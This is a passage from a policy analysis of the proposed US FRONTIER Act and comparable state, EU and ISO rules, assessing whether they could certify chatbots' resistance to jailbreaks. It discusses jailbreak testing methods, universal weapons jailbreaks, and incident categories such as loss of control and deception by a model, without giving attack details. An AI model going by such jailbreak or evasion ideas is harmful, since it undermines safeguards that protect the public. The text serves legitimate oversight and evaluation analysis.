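The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This partly settles whether a comparison of added risk may include other chatbots, which GAO's test left open. A provider couldn't use this exclusion to excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 in June was an argument of that type. But the weapons clause covers only assistance that is "not publicly available" and doesn't mention other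 models, so a company's lawyers could try the argument there.

### What companies would publish

A large developer's safety framework would have to explain which risk thresholds the company uses, how it tests models against them, how it decides whether to release a model, and how it uses outsiders to check its safeguards. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Those requirements could include a jailbreak test, but the bill doesn't require one.

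With every new or substantially modified model, the developer would publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Knowingly giving a false impression in this report would be a violation. The government would get the full report, but developers could redact from the public version anything that would reveal their "risk-prevention mechanisms", such as filters. A school choosing a chatbot might therefore read that the company had tested its safeguards but find the success rate redacted.

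Developers would usually not have to report a newly discovered jailbreak. The bill would give them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but the definition covers only stolen or altered weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model, and certain kinds of deception by a model. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would not count until somebody had used it to cause a catastrophe. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially, but the same definition applies, so the bill wouldn't give independent researchers the reporting route that Barton-Cooper and Gleave found missing.

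The bill also leaves unclear whether loosening a filter would count as a "substantial modification". Its examples are releasing the weights, allowing a new kind of fine-tuning, and adding a feature. If the bookshop's provider changed a filter threshold, whether that counted would depend on criteria the Commerce Department has not yet written.

### How IVOs are licensed and paid

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the IVOs. An applicant submits a plan describing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, how it would keep them up to date, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

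The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence, or used methods that new technology had made obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives an IVO a good reason to report weaknesses. Other sanctions are mild, since the fines in this part of the bill apply only to developers, and nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

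The bill has few rules on how IVOs are paid. A very large developer must "retain" an IVO, which suggests that the developer picks and pays it, but no clause sets a fee or limits how much of an IVO's income may come from one client. The bill forbids paying the annual compliance auditor based on the result, and it forbids any financial interest between auditor and company. It doesn't repeat those rules for IVOs, whose verdicts matter more, and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. Casper and colleagues' warning that companies may choose lenient auditors applies here, especially since each IVO could propose its own tests. The bill would at least require GAO to report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

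The new office would also start with little experience. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that an earlier draft gave most of these powers to the director of CAISI, the government body that has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, but that the current bill never mentions CAISI.

Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence, but the bill sets no date for issuing that licence. If the regulations took the full 180 days and the first licence another six months, companies would have about two years from enactment to hire an IVO. The first report could come six months after that.

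### What an IVO would verify

The annual compliance auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while an IVO checks whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. The IVO would get access to unredacted documents, records, staff and systems, similar to the access Brundage and colleagues propose for their middle assurance levels.

Good enough, in the bill's terms, means that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. If an IVO expressed everything in money, the condition would be

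B > p × L,

where B is the benefit per year, p the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and L the damage.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot brings benefits of $20 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The chatbot passes if the chance of a catastrophe is below 20%. Suppose also that ten groups a year would try to build a weapon, and each would have a 1% chance of succeeding with the chatbot's full help. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10%, so the chatbot passes with no safeguards at all. A rival chatbot with the same knowledge of weapons but benefits of only $5 billion has to keep the chance below 5%, so its safeguards would have to stop about half of the groups.

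Few people would accept a 10% yearly chance of such a catastrophe, and an IVO wouldn't have to either. The bill doesn't require converting deaths into dollars or multiplying probability by damage, so an IVO could give much more weight to lives. But a careful IVO and a permissive one could then reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot and both defend them under the bill's definition. The definition also allows a more useful chatbot to be easier to jailbreak than a less useful one, which is odd for a safety requirement.

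The company's own thresholds, the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, or the metrics in an IVO's plan could set a definite level of resistance to jailbreaks. Supporters regard this flexibility as a strength. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likewise prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards in law, since capabilities and best practices change. The history of jailbreak testing supports them, since a 2023 law requiring chatbots to resist the 85 jailbreaks Deng and colleagues collected would be nearly useless today.

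But a law can leave the method open and still require everyone to use the same one at any given time. If one IVO tested with single messages and another with whole conversations, as Cisco did, a provider could pick the IVO more likely to give it a good result. The Under Secretary could prevent this by regulation, through the minimum requirements for assessments, so the quality of the scheme depends heavily on them. The bill says these requirements must take existing best practices into account.

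### What follows a failed assessment

An IVO would report at least every six months. If it found the safeguards inadequate, the procedure would be as follows:

1. The IVO sends its report, with recommended corrections, to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do.
3. The IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
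4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the IVO's opinion and main findings to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

None of these steps takes the chatbot offline. A company would face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting the findings, but the bill contains no fine for failing the assessment. The Under Secretary's regulations might require corrections, and a company could be fined for breaking its own published framework. Still, a company that cooperated fully, published a damning report and changed little could probably keep selling its product for some time.

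Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticises the bill for leaving the decision to release a dangerous model to developers, who have a strong incentive to release it. The bill indeed requires no approval before release. It regulates mainly through disclosure, which works only if customers, insurers or officials react to what they read.

The bill has something close to a rule for when a finding lapses. If an IVO determines, because of new information or a changed model, that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, it must report this within seven days. Suppose an IVO approves a provider's safeguards in January and a researcher publishes a universal jailbreak in March. The jailbreak is clearly new information, but the seven days begin only when the IVO concludes that its finding is no longer valid, and the bill sets no deadline for reaching that conclusion. The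 Under Secretary could speed up the process by ordering an extra assessment at any time.

### Emergency orders

The exception is an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that identified one would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. The Secretary could limit an order to certain users or uses, and could make it depend on whether the company has specified safeguards in place. This is the closest the bill comes to a binding jailbreak requirement, because the Secretary could allow a model back online once a particular filter worked.

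An emergency order would come with more explanation than the directive that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. It would have to describe the risk, the restrictions and the criteria for lifting them. The company could ask for a hearing, see the information the Secretary relied on, and make the Secretary prove that the evidence was adequate.

A repeat of June could still look much the same to outsiders. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which requires no technical assessment and, if the danger is too pressing, no warning. Such an order can last 45 days, and Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks. Until a final order replaced it, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. Congress would receive a copy within three days, but the Secretary would have to publish only final orders, renewals, and decisions to lift an order. The public might learn the reasons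 for a suspension only when it ended, or never if the order lapsed.

The bill would make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use other powers for other reasons. In June, officials were reportedly also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, and the bill wouldn't clearly rule out another export-control order on that ground.

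### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is not law. LegiScan's record of the bill, *US HB9925* (2026), showed in September that the House had referred it to two committees the day it was introduced and had taken no action since. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. He also wanted to add language on keeping models contained, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

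That timetable seems to have slipped. On 16 September, Trahan and Rep. Don Beyer called on House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The same day, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, declined to commit to a date for a vote on a bipartisan AI proposal, presumably this one. He said a vote might not come until the following year (Mark, *No AI regulation until next year*, 2026). If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

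They seem likely to try. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argued on 1 December that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterm elections and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced a proposal separate from the bill on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

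### Rules that already exist

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The federal bill borrows much of its language from this law, including most of the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, and each company decides how hard its chatbot should be to jailbreak.

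Illinois went further with SB 315, which adds an annual independent audit. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Illinois legislature passed the bill shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft, the Great American AI Act. By October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed Illinois, California and New York as states that had enacted frontier AI laws. An annual audit can establish whether a company ran the jailbreak tests it promised, but the auditor needs a pass mark set elsewhere to judge whether the results are good enough.

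In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 on AI security set up a voluntary framework for examining frontier models before release. It may well be useful, since government testers have found serious jailbreaks under voluntary arrangements before. But a company that expects to fail can skip the examination, and when officials wanted Fable 5 offline that same month, they used export controls.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 details these duties. Its safety chapter goes further than the American texts by naming jailbreaking and calling for safeguards that are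 sufficiently robust against it, but it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". Formal European standards are meant to replace the code eventually, and a company that followed one would be presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies have worked mainly on high-risk uses such as hiring software, and that work is late, so providers of general-purpose models rely on the code.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American and international rules for frontier models have converged on four measures, including a safety framework that the company regularly updates. It also observes that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. This may partly explain why none of these rules sets a pass mark for jailbreak resistance, since the industry had no common one for legislators to copy.

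If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act as the laws this clause targets. The clause also covers any requirement that a developer obtain certification before releasing a model. A state therefore could not require every provider to obtain a certificate of resistance to weapons jailbreaks, though it could still require one from companies that want to sell chatbots to its own agencies, because the bill leaves state purchasing rules alone. As a result, a state university hospital might have stronger protection than a private hospital.

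### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

The ISO/IEC 42001 standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. An accredited certification body inspects these and issues a certificate if they meet the standard. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller inspection every year.

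Suppose the bookshop wants a certificate. It writes a policy that requires staff to test the chatbot every month, names a person responsible, records the results and investigates failures. In March the chatbot gives away 20 endings in 200 jailbreak attempts. The manager records this, discusses it at the next review and schedules an improvement. The inspector finds that the shop followed its procedure, and the shop keeps its certificate. This is the correct result under the standard, which sets no maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The shop could have kept its certificate even if the chatbot had given away 150 endings.

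Anthropic, for example, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, and the next month four people passed all eight levels of its public jailbreak challenge. The certificate was still accurate, because a well-managed company should run such challenges and record the results, but a buyer would have been wrong to treat it as evidence about jailbreaks.

A good management system probably makes a company more likely to notice and repair jailbreaks, but how much more likely is unknown. Two companies can hold the same certificate even if one's chatbot is a hundred times more resistant to jailbreaks than the other's.

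### The dispute over mandatory audits

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed the idea of mandatory third-party reviews. Some people who had disliked the first draft also supported the bill. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage founded, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal so far, though she wanted further changes. She welcomed its auditing provisions and its narrower limits on state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that these limits have no expiry date, so states would remain bound even if the federal scheme worked badly.

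Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants more than the bill offers. In his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that after a big jump in capability, a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the new model to build the next one. The evaluators inside companies may be the most useful of these measures against jailbreaks, since they could notice a change to a filter the day it was made.

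Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, typically by supporting rules that their smaller competitors can't afford. That is a fair suspicion whenever a market leader asks for regulation. But the cost objection would be fairly weak against the FRONTIER Act, because only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development would need an IVO. By the estimates of Brundage and colleagues, an audit would cost a tiny fraction of that. Capture could more plausibly happen through the test methods, because the few companies that hire IVOs will know more about jailbreaks than the new Under Secretary and will have their own views on which tests count as best practice.

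The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes the more practical objection that the test methods such audits require don't exist yet. This is partly right. FAR.AI has a workable method for fixed attacks, and AISI has one for measuring expert effort, but nobody has an agreed method for the adaptive attacks in long conversations that a determined attacker would use. The bill's wording makes the problem worse. Before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary must find its whole plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses are acceptably safe. An honest official might be unable to find that of any plan, and the central part of the Act would then never take effect, because the duty to hire an IVO begins only after the first licence. A less demanding official would license somebody anyway, and the verdicts would sound more certain than the methods allow.

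The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has argued in *Assessing AI* (2025) that no single kind of assessment serves every purpose, so each assessment's scope and the assessor's independence have to fit its goal. An IVO's review of a whole company suits a regulator who wants to know whether the company is careless about weapons, but it is much less useful to a school, which wants to know about one chatbot with one set of filters, and mostly about harms far short of a catastrophe.

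The table compares the instruments on the four things a certificate of jailbreak resistance would need.

| Instrument | Written requirement | Test method | Qualified independent tester | When the result lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk; no jailbreak level | Each IVO proposes its own | Licensed IVO, hired by the company | IVO reports within seven days of deciding that a finding no longer holds |
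| California SB 53 | The company's own framework | The company's choice | Not required | New report for a new or substantially modified model |
| Illinois SB 315 | No common jailbreak level | No common jailbreak test | Annual independent audit | Next annual audit |
| Executive Order 14409 | None that binds companies | None that binds companies | Not required | No rule |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Safeguards "sufficiently" robust against jailbreaks | State-of-the-art adversarial testing; no standard test | Outside evaluators in some cases | Company updates its report when its safety argument no longer holds |
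| ISO/IEC 42001 | Detailed, but for management only | Inspection of procedures and records | Accredited certification body | Three years, with yearly inspections |
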